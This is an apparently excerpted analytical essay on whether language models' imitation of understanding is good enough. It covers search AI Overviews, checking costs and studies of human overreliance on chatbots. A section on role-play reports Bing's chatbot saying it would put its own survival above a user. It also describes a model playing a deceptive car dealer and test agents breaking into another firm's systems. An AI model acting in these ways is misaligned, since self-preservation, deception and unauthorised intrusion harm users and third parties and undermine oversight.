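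Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The cited pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus. Gemini may answer mainly from its weights, so that the pages make little difference. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that support it, which is close to the design that Metzler and colleagues warned about. The audit can't show which explanation is right, but comparing Gemini's answers to the same questions with and without retrieval would help.

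The way support was measured may also explain the finding. An overview with citations had only about four statements that HallOumi could judge, and HallOumi's judgments differed from people's on 19 percent of the statements in the sample. The support score for any one overview is therefore very noisy, which would hide a moderate relation. And since the overviews lost most of their points for omissions, a score based on what they did say could hardly predict the result. The finding is a good reason not to treat links as a sign of accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that retrieved pages don't improve answers.

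### How good the cited pages are

The audits' findings on source quality seem to contradict each other. Xu and colleagues rated websites from 0 to 1 on a credibility scale that combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public. Sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page. Agnoli and colleagues instead scored individual pages on six criteria, such as whether they name a qualified author and disclose funding. The ordinary results did slightly better on four, with no clear difference on the other two.

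Most of the contradiction disappears when both audits use the same part of the results page. Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with the top five ordinary results, while Xu and colleagues' average covers the whole first page, where half of the links lead to Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms. When Xu and colleagues looked only at the top five results, the overviews' sources were about as credible as those results (0.740 against 0.734) and less credible than the top result alone (0.777). The overviews therefore draw on better pages than the first-page average, but not better than the ones most readers would have opened anyway.

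The overviews also cited only 44.4 percent of the top five search results for the health questions. Compared with those results, they relied more on commercial sites such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on the Cleveland Clinic and the British National Health Service. The retrievers' bias toward short pages and answers near the start of a page could contribute to these differences, though neither audit tested this.

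Better pages didn't clearly lead to better answers. In the health audit, page quality correlated only weakly with accuracy and completeness, positively under one set of quality criteria (0.10) and negatively under the other (−0.05). Xu and colleagues likewise describe source quality and claim support as largely independent.

### Whether anyone checks

A citation protects a reader only if someone follows it. In a field experiment, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen (2026) found that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and increased searches ending without any click by 33 percent. According to Xu and colleagues, users did not report greater satisfaction in return.

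This is only indirect evidence of whether people check overviews. Someone who wants the time of a football match has no reason to click once the overview gives it, and a click on an ordinary result may not be an attempt to check the overview. Still, people who leave the page without clicking have not compared the answer with any source during that search. Agnoli and colleagues also cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study as evidence that people rarely check overviews against their sources. If so, the comparing that Shah and Bender want to protect is already becoming less common, even though overviews link to their sources.

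Thorough checking takes a lot of work, since the average overview in Xu and colleagues' sample made 13 claims and cited eight pages. Bender argues that checking a chatbot's output properly takes longer than finding the answer some other way. That is probably true for someone who checks everything, but a patient may need to confirm only the one sentence they are about to act on. It is hard to know when to check, and citations give little help with this if they look the same beside supported and unsupported claims.

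Bender also says that a system that is right 95 percent of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will trust it more. Whether this is true depends on how much more they check the worse system. In 100 answers, the better system makes 5 mistakes and the worse one makes 50. If people never checked the better system, and checking an answer always revealed any mistake, they would have to check more than 90 percent of the worse system's answers to end up with fewer uncaught mistakes. Few people would keep using a system that needed so much checking. But her point holds for the better system's 5 mistakes, which people are less likely to look for.

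Overviews could also reduce the supply of good pages to cite. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the cited pages carried advertising, which earns money only when people visit. An overview without understanding of its own depends on what the people who wrote these pages understood, and some of them may stop writing if nobody visits.

Software could do some of the checking that readers don't. Before showing an answer, a company could run a checker like the one Xu and colleagues used and remove the claims that fail. This would probably have caught the claim about Artemis II, but not the answer about Kannada, because that answer was in the source.

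## Whether imitation is enough for practical purposes

A program that deletes unsupported claims from a language model's answers makes them more reliable without improving the model's understanding. People who only want reliable answers may have no reason to care whether the model understands anything.

### The argument that results are enough

The argument for not caring has three premises and a conclusion:

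1. People who use these systems for practical work need correct results.
2. They can measure how often the results are correct.
3. Once they know that, finding out how the system produces its results wouldn't change what they should do.
4. So for practical purposes it doesn't matter whether the system understands.

Queloz and Beckmann call people who think this way "indifferentists". They cite a 2020 paper by the philosopher Maya Krishnan and a 2025 interview with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, but add that people act on the view more often than they defend it in print. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described a culture in machine learning in which it doesn't matter how a system does a task as long as it does it well. Lin holds a milder version of the view, and would ask which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind.

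A related philosophical theory, reliabilism, holds that a belief is warranted if a reliable process produced it. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people in general implicitly adopt this theory towards machine learning. The philosopher Juan Durán defends a version for algorithms, arguing that people have good grounds for accepting an output if a reliable algorithm generated it. His signs of reliability include formal methods, performance measures, the skills of experts and the practices of research communities. These cover much more than a test score, and some depend on what the experts understand.

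### Tasks with a cheap check

The argument that imitation is enough is strongest for tasks where checking a result is much easier than producing it. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules, so a mathematician can rely on the theorem even if the model found the proof by blind trial and error. Code is similar, because a developer can run hundreds of tests on it in seconds.

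Lin describes several systems that, like FunSearch, generate candidates and use a checker to select the good ones. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a program that makes logical deductions to solve geometry problems at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad. Across 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Lin notes that this approach is weaker when the criteria for a good answer are ambiguous or contested.

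Even when a check is easy to run, somebody has to understand the task well enough to write it. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and tests only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. Proof checkers have a similar limit. They confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses what they meant.

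### When people need more than a correct result

A judge who gets the right sentence from an AI model still has to give the defendant reasons for it. A student who copies correct answers may learn nothing. Shah and Bender have a similar worry about a search engine that never makes mistakes. So the first premise is false for some users, though it seems true for someone who wants a spreadsheet formula.

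A system's results can also differ from those of the people who use it. Lin reports a 2024 randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with ordinary resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with ordinary resources. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then synthesized the two assessments. Doctors reached 82 to 85 percent accuracy this way, compared with 75 percent using ordinary resources.

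A score for the model alone is therefore a poor guide when a doctor makes the final decision. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that the opacity of medical machine learning is a problem so far as it undermines either success on new cases or the decisions that clinicians and machines make together. But the trials partly support the indifferentists, because the improvement came from a better way of working and nobody had to find out how GPT-4 reached its diagnoses.

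In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. He thinks patients who found this out would feel that her explanations had lost something essential. In one of his team's experiments, 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources. Even when the models reached conclusions similar to the people's, the models' written justifications reflected patterns in language, while the people referred to outside facts and experience.

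Those justifications are weak evidence of how the models reached their ratings, given that Claude's account of its addition didn't match its calculation. An indifferentist would also ask how the imaginary doctor's patients fared. If they did as well as other doctors' patients for years, many would probably go back to her. But learning about her training would still be useful, because it suggests where she is likely to fail. She may be bad at anything that written reports describe poorly, such as how a swelling feels.

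### Which past cases count

The second premise has a similar gap, because people can measure past results but have to decide about a new case. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient and gets an intriguing diagnosis. She can't infer much about this diagnosis from the model's score of 95 percent on a test of medical diagnosis, because the model may have relied on shortcuts that fail for this patient.

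A doctor could look only at how the model did on similar patients, but then she has to know which patients are similar. Suppose her patient developed a rash soon after starting a new drug, and she asked the model because she doesn't know whether the drug or an infection caused it. The relevant cases are other people who took the drug if the drug caused the rash, but other people with the infection if the infection did, so she doesn't know which cases to look at.

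An accurate average can also mislead. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The model is reliable near a pylon and less so in the middle of a gap, where its output is a guess based on the pylons on either side. If a bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But 20 percent of the crossing is on the short span and 80 percent is on the long one, so the average span a person experiences while crossing is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Twice as many pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80 percent of the crossing would still be on the longer ones.

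Gans turns the picture into a formula. For a task x between two things the model knows, at positions a and b, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. Using the model is worth 1 − σ²/q, and not using it is worth 0, where q is high when errors matter little or are easy to catch.

With q = 1, someone who can't see the pylons gets 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13 per task, and is better off without the model. Someone who can see them uses the model only on the short span, which is a fifth of the tasks. They gain 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67, on each of those tasks, which averages to 0.13 across all tasks. The model is the same in both cases, so the second person benefits only because they know where it works.

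Developers could correct the misleading average by testing a model on tasks in the proportions that users bring to it. The score would then reflect the 6.8 metres rather than the 5. It would still be an average, so a user with one question wouldn't know which span they were on.

### The reintroduction argument

Queloz and Beckmann also attack the third premise. They argue that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones without mentioning understanding ends up drawing the same distinctions under other names. They call this the reintroduction argument, and it goes roughly as follows for the doctor with the puzzling patient:

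1. She has to decide whether to trust this particular diagnosis.
2. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help, because it fits good and bad diagnoses equally well. Calling the model a pattern matcher doesn't help either, since some patterns reflect the causes of a disease and others only the wording of medical texts.
3. A track record doesn't help enough, because she can't tell which past cases resemble this one.
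4. She therefore needs to know about the process that produced the diagnosis, since only something that persists from case to case can support trust in a new one.
5. The useful questions about that process are whether it responds to the causes of the disease, copes with unfamiliar cases, fits with what the model says about treatment and follows a general rule.
6. Philosophers use these same questions to explain what understanding is, so she is asking about understanding whatever she calls it.

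An indifferentist can accept most of this without using the word "understanding". An engineer can test whether a diagnosis stays the same when the wording changes without having a theory of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann would say that the engineer has conceded the point, but by then the disagreement is largely about vocabulary.

The fourth step is more doubtful. If a blood test can confirm the diagnosis, the doctor can order one and doesn't need to know anything about the process. The argument is strong only when she has no such test, can't afford it or can't wait for the result.

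Asking whether a model understands doesn't solve the problem of similar cases either. Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands something only over a certain range of cases, so the doctor still has to decide whether her patient falls within that range. Knowing the model's mechanism can help. Anyone who knows how Claude adds can predict that it will make mistakes when its rough estimate is too far off, but few doctors will know as much about how a model reaches a diagnosis.

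People can test a model from the outside by altering their questions. If someone asks about taking painkillers with warfarin, then replaces warfarin with a drug that has no effect on bleeding, the advice should change. A model that merely reacts to the word "warfarin" would pass this test, so it helps to try another blood thinner too.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Indifferentists reply that reliability under stated conditions is all anyone needs, and they have good support in the history of medicine. Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They relied on its results, and waiting for the explanation would have been foolish. *Trust in AI* (2022) adds that people with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device. People also bet on chess experts because of their past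 results, without being able to follow their thinking.

Whether imitation is enough depends largely on the conditions stated for its use. The leaflet in a packet of aspirin gives the dose, the people who shouldn't take it and the drugs to avoid with it, and every tablet contains the same substance. Chatbot users, by contrast, can ask anything in any words, and the company may replace the model without their noticing. Chess is more constrained than conversation because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. Pacemaker patients may not know how the device works, but they benefit from its engineers' understanding of it.

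Aspirin also shows how knowing a drug's mechanism helps. Trials of aspirin for headaches don't show what happens when people take it with warfarin, but someone who knows that aspirin makes it harder for platelets to clump together can predict more bleeding before anyone tests the combination. This knowledge is most useful outside the tested conditions, so people who can stay within those conditions can often manage without it. Staying within them is hard when nobody has written them down, as with most questions people ask a chatbot.

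### When a check is worth its cost

How much reliability people need depends on what errors and checks cost. In an invented example, let p be the probability that an answer is right, C the cost of acting on a wrong one and k the cost of a check that catches every error. An unchecked answer costs (1 − p)C on average, so leaving it unchecked is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C<k,\quad\text{or}\quad p>1-\frac{k}{C}$$

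With k = 2 and C = 10, the threshold is 0.8. The table gives the average cost per answer for easy questions, hard questions and an equal mix.

| Policy | Easy (p = 0.95) | Hard (p = 0.70) | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| Check everything | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Check only hard questions | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

But a user can't see which p applies. Someone who knows only that the model is right 82.5 percent of the time will check nothing and lose an average of 1.75 per answer. If they could tell the hard questions from the easy ones, they would lose an average of 1.25. A reliable sign of which questions are hard is therefore worth up to 0.5 per answer.

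The sign is useless if errors do enough harm. If the harm from an error is set at 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.998, and the user should check the easy questions too. Mistakes about blood thinners may well be that harmful, and looking up two drugs in a reference takes only a minute.

Real checks miss some errors, so a check that catches a share r of errors is worth running only if k is less than r(1 − p)C. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) found that an automatic checker flagged between 22 and 72 percent of wrong answers, depending on the model. For the hard questions in the example, those rates would reduce the expected loss by 0.66 and 2.16 per answer, so a check with k = 2 would be worth running only at the higher rate. The checker in the experiments had a far lower k, since each check took only about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time.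 However, the models corrected only 21 to 51 percent of the wrong answers it flagged.

Checks also have limits when one AI program passes its output to another. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) finds that a stronger check of the second program's input is worthwhile only if its extra cost is less than the product of three quantities: the loss from an error, the extra share of bad inputs it catches, and the probability that the input is bad and the second program makes no mistake of its own. If most errors come from the second program, even a perfect check of its input has little benefit.

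*The Checking Problem* (2026) suggests that the cost of checking may limit the use of AI in regulated firms more than the number of errors does. Copying names and amounts from forms is slow, but checking the copies is quick, so a tool can pay for itself even if a person reviews everything. When the work depends on judgement, a proper check takes nearly as long as making the decision from scratch. The paper advises firms to ask vendors whether a system can signal that it may be wrong, as well as how accurate it is. The table supports this advice, provided the signal identifies the hard questions.

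### When imitation is enough

These costs also have to be compared with the alternative. Let w be the average cost of getting an answer without the system, including any errors that result. Someone should use the system if the cheaper of its two options, unchecked or checked, costs less than w:

$$\min\bigl\{(1-p)\,C,\;\; k+(1-r)(1-p)\,C\bigr\}<w$$

Understanding doesn't appear in this formula, so the indifferentists are right that a system that only imitates it can be good enough. A mediocre system can be worth using when w is high, as it may be for someone who can't reach a doctor or a pharmacist. But p has to be the figure for the type of question the person is asking, and they need evidence for it. A good record on such questions provides that evidence. Without one, evidence that the system understands the subject is one of the few other things that could support the figure.

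Imitation is enough when people need only the result, and either someone runs a practical check that catches most of the serious errors or the system has a record of few errors on similar questions under conditions that haven't changed.

| Task | What people can rely on | Is imitation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a formally stated theorem | A proof checker | Yes |
| Copying amounts from invoices | Comparison with the invoices | Yes |
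| Advising on a common pair of drugs | A drug reference, or tests on that pair | Yes, if someone uses the reference or ran the tests |
| Diagnosing a patient with several rare diseases | Sometimes a confirming test, otherwise very little | Only if there is such a test |

The formula uses averages, so it is a better guide to small, frequent losses than to deaths. It also treats errors as independent, but a model that is wrong about a drug may mislead everyone who asks about it, whereas a pharmacist with the same mistaken belief misleads only their own customers.

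### Imitation can be enough to do harm

If results are what matter, harmful results matter too. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. A hidden prompt typically introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such an assistant would, but the conversation can also lead it to play a different character. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The paper attributes this to the many characters in the training text who want to live, including the murderous computers of science fiction, and says that nothing in the system wanted to survive.

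The paper uses the game of twenty questions to show how loosely a model commits to a role. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object doesn't settle on one. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates that reply, it may name another that fits equally well.

The argument about harm has four steps:

1. A model can produce the words that a character with goals would produce, whether or not it has goals itself.
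2. If it is connected to email, social media or a bank account, some of those words become actions.
3. The effect of an action on other people doesn't depend on whether the system meant it.
4. So a system that plays a harmful part can do the harm that a real person in that part would do.

Shanahan and colleagues remark that someone who had sent real money to a real account would find "little consolation" in learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

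They also describe a model that plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to mislead the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage. It has to keep track of what each buyer knows, but it doesn't need a wish to deceive them.

An investigator could expose this dealer by posing as each buyer in turn. Asking the same question several times in one conversation probably wouldn't work. Shanahan and colleagues expect answers that a model makes up on the spot to vary a lot when it generates them again. They expect a false fact stored in its weights to come out much the same each time, and a lie that seems deliberate may do so too. *The Checking Problem* recommends running the same input three times because it takes almost no effort, but this will mostly catch the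 made-up answers.

The fourth step needs a qualification, because playing a part doesn't give a model skills it lacks. A model that plays a chess grandmaster can still lose to a good amateur. But many harmful parts require less skill than helpful ones. Surface competence can be enough for a fraudster, who may be happy with a message that fools one recipient in a thousand, while a drug adviser who is right one time in a thousand is useless.

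Shanahan and colleagues mainly discuss models straight from pretraining, and they say it is unclear how well the idea of role-play fits models with further training. This doubt does not affect the argument about harm, because even if further training gave a model goals of its own, its emails and payments would have the same effects. In 2026, AI agents that a developer was testing broke into another company's computer systems without authorisation, and the company had to deal with the intrusion whether or not the agents understood what they were doing.

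## Why people credit fluent systems with understanding

People often respond to a chatbot as if it means what it writes, whether or not it does. They did so as early as the 1960s, with a program that had no knowledge of any subject.

### ELIZA's rules and its users

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how his program answers the sentence "It seems that you hate me". It applies a template to the sentence:

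(0 YOU 0 ME)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, so the template cuts the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A matching rule then builds the reply:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The 3 stands for the third part, so the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". It treats "hate" as a string of letters to copy. If someone typed "It seems that you grobble me", the same rule would produce "What makes you think I grobble you". Weizenbaum compares this to a foreigner who catches only the words "you" and "me" and wants to seem interested.

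Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. People who typed to ELIZA made similar assumptions, which helped them feel heard and understood. They credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

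Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had asked to talk to ELIZA alone, is the best-known example of someone crediting a fluent program with understanding. Seton Hill University's notes on ELIZA quote Richard Wallace, who built a later chatbot, as saying that she was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the records of her conversations. Her outrage is weak evidence that she thought the program understood her, since people also want to keep their diaries private.

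Weizenbaum wrote that once people see a program's rules, they think "I could have written that" and stop calling the program intelligent. Language models are harder to explain this way, because nobody wrote their rules and researchers have traced only some of their circuits.

### From one answer to the next

ELIZA's users had little evidence of its ability except its fluency. Language models also give correct answers, and in people a fluent and correct answer is good evidence of further ability. A student who solves a college physics problem can almost certainly do school arithmetic, because the physics requires it. As the potemkin study suggested, this inference is less reliable for a language model.

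Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*, studied how people infer what else a model can do from the answers they have seen it give. They imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. B can do more than A, but someone who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may well trust it with all of mathematics.

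Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three types. Model A's users soon discover its limits, ask it only the arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. Model B's users ask all 300 questions and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, model A is more useful despite being less capable, because its users know which questions to avoid.

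To find out how people generalise in practice, Vafa and colleagues asked people recruited online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. It produced 18,972 such judgments about questions from 79 types of test.

With randomly chosen pairs of questions, people usually left their estimate unchanged. They didn't, for example, infer anything about arithmetic from an answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore favoured pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They also trained BERT to predict which pairs would do so. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified the pair that did about 81 percent of the time, so people generalise in fairly regular ways.

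The regularities can mislead people. Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, which it got wrong. Llama-2 also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two actions was clearly wrong.

### Why a better model can score worse

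Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's expectations matched the results of eight models. Let y be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the probability that people give to a correct answer. The score for one question is

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

People score well if they expect success where the model succeeds and failure where it fails. The weight α sets how much the failures matter. It is 1 for a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than not, and 99 for a user who wants to be 99 percent sure of success. The researchers averaged the scores over pairs of questions and divided the result by the highest possible score.

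| Confidence the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (largest version) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (a small model) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50 percent and the worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because these models give people false confidence.

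The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. At 99 percent, the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs are also BERT's predictions of what people would think after seeing one answer, but regular users see many.

The score also leaves out how often each model is wrong. At 99 percent, it depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly. Suppose GPT-4 is wrong on 20 questions in 100 and a weaker model on 60, and people rely on 60 percent of each model's wrong answers. They would then act on 12 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 36 from the weaker model. It is still important that people hardly foresee a strong model's errors better than a weak one's, but this doesn't make the weak model safer.

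### The confidence that wording conveys

People who judge each answer separately, instead of generalising from earlier ones, have to rely on how it is written. A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information reaches the reader.

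The experiments used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a small version of GPT-4o for trivia. For a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. The 301 participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

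When one answer was right and another wrong, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates for GPT-3.5 were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

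This error may be smaller in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 80 percent of the time would be far off on these questions but perhaps about right on easier ones. The choice of questions doesn't so easily explain why participants could barely tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones.

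In a further experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each had a long version, a short version and a bare statement of about nine words. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording, so people do notice expressions of doubt when a model includes them.

People also trusted the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than the bare statements. The long explanations typically ran to between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. But the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

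Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their probabilities justify. Human raters tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so training on their ratings may encourage models to write that way. Also, once a model has written "The answer is A", the most probable continuation may be an argument for A. The experiments didn't test either idea.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

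In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a preprint from July, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined whether people decline to use answers they can't judge. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

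The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, gave Monica's car as a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo. It got nearly all such questions wrong.

In Study 1a, half the participants could consult the model on any question. Those without it declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those with it. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers instead showed wrong answers it had written earlier. Participants declined to answer 44 percent of the time without the model and 3 percent with it.

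Studies 2 to 4 added payment for half of the participants. Those participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Study | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
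| 3: payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: advice shown unasked | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, when people were not paid, those with the model attempted nearly every question but got only 10 percent right, compared with 28 percent for those who had only their own memory. The model must therefore have led some people to give up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly. Yet people with the model had an average confidence of 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

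When people had the model available, payment raised the share of correct answers by only 5 to 7 percentage points in each study. In Studies 2 and 3, payment also led people to consult the model slightly less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3). Payment clearly increased how often they declined to answer only in Studies 3 and 4, and they still declined far less often than people without the model. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having the model would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no good evidence of this in any of the three studies.

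In Study 2, paid participants who had the model were right 17 percent of the time and wrong 81 percent of the time, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over six questions. Those without it lost about 8 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

Study 4 is the closest to a Google search, where an AI Overview appears without anyone requesting it. The model's answer was on the screen from the start, and people declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it. Showing the answer unasked therefore did little to protect them, though the study doesn't show what they would have done with ordinary search results below the answer.

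### What the film questions leave open

The experiments can't show whether AI advice makes people less accurate in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong. With a model that was usually right, the same willingness to follow it would have raised the scores. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three newer models, including GPT-5.5, which often answered these questions correctly, although all three got the one about Monica's car wrong.

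Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants couldn't have known it was unreliable. They got no feedback, and few people would guess that a language model does badly on questions like the colour of a cartoon turtle. Someone who has found chatbots right about films nine times out of ten is being reasonable if they follow the next answer, even if the researchers have arranged for it to be wrong.

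According to Marcoccia and colleagues, a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The results also fit a simpler account in which the threshold doesn't change and people believe the answer. When gains and losses are equal, answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above one half. Paid participants with the model gave an average confidence of 73.5. If they meant this roughly as a probability, they had good reason to answer, and their mistake was believing the model. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that they can't yet distinguish between explanations of this type.

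The experiments don't show how much of the effect depends on the source being an AI, because no group saw the same wrong answers attributed to a stranger or printed on a card.

The researchers also didn't ask the participants whether they thought the model understood films. People can trust a telephone directory without believing that it understands anything. The studies by Vafa and by Steyvers and their colleagues have the same limitation, because they measured how often people expected a model to be right. ELIZA's users came closer to crediting a machine with understanding, but the evidence about them is mostly anecdotes and Weizenbaum's own impressions. The newer experiments do show that people act on a model's answers much as they would if they thought it understood.

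### Cognitive surrender

An experiment that varies whether the advice is right can measure its benefits as well as its harm. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

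Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o on each of seven puzzles. For each puzzle, a hidden prompt made it argue for either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

People without the AI solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They were also about 12 percentage points more confident than people without it, although roughly half of the AI's answers were wrong.

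These figures also show how reliable advice has to be before access to it helps. If the AI is right with probability p, and people treat it as they did in this experiment, the percentage of puzzles they solve is

$$31.5+(71.0-31.5)\,p$$

This exceeds 45.8 once p is above about 0.36, so even an AI that was wrong half the time left people slightly better off on average, at about 51 percent. The same habit did so much damage in the film experiments because p was close to zero there.

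Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people deliberately hand over a task but stay in charge, as with a calculator. When participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender and overriding it with the correct answer as offloading. By this measure, 73 percent of such cases were surrender.

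We can't tell from that count which people didn't think and which thought but were fooled. The AI argued for the answer that already tempts most people, and more than half of the answers given without AI were wrong. Some participants had presumably already thought of the same wrong answer, and others may have considered the AI's argument carefully and been convinced. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is better evidence of the AI's influence than the 80 percent who followed it, because it compares participants who saw the AI's answer with people who faced the same tempting answer without AI.

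Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' view that AI is now as influential in decisions as intuition and deliberation. That claim goes well beyond what their seven puzzles can show. In the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to.

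Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback raised the share of wrong AI answers they rejected from 20 to 42 percent. Payment had a smaller effect in the film experiments, perhaps because the feedback here showed people that the AI was often wrong, or because people can check the answer to a puzzle by thinking about it but can't work out what car Monica drives that way.

### Rejecting good advice

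Overreliance means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy on the case warrants. People also make the opposite mistake and rely on a system too little. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. They also cite later work in which people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's on structured tasks, so neither tendency is universal.

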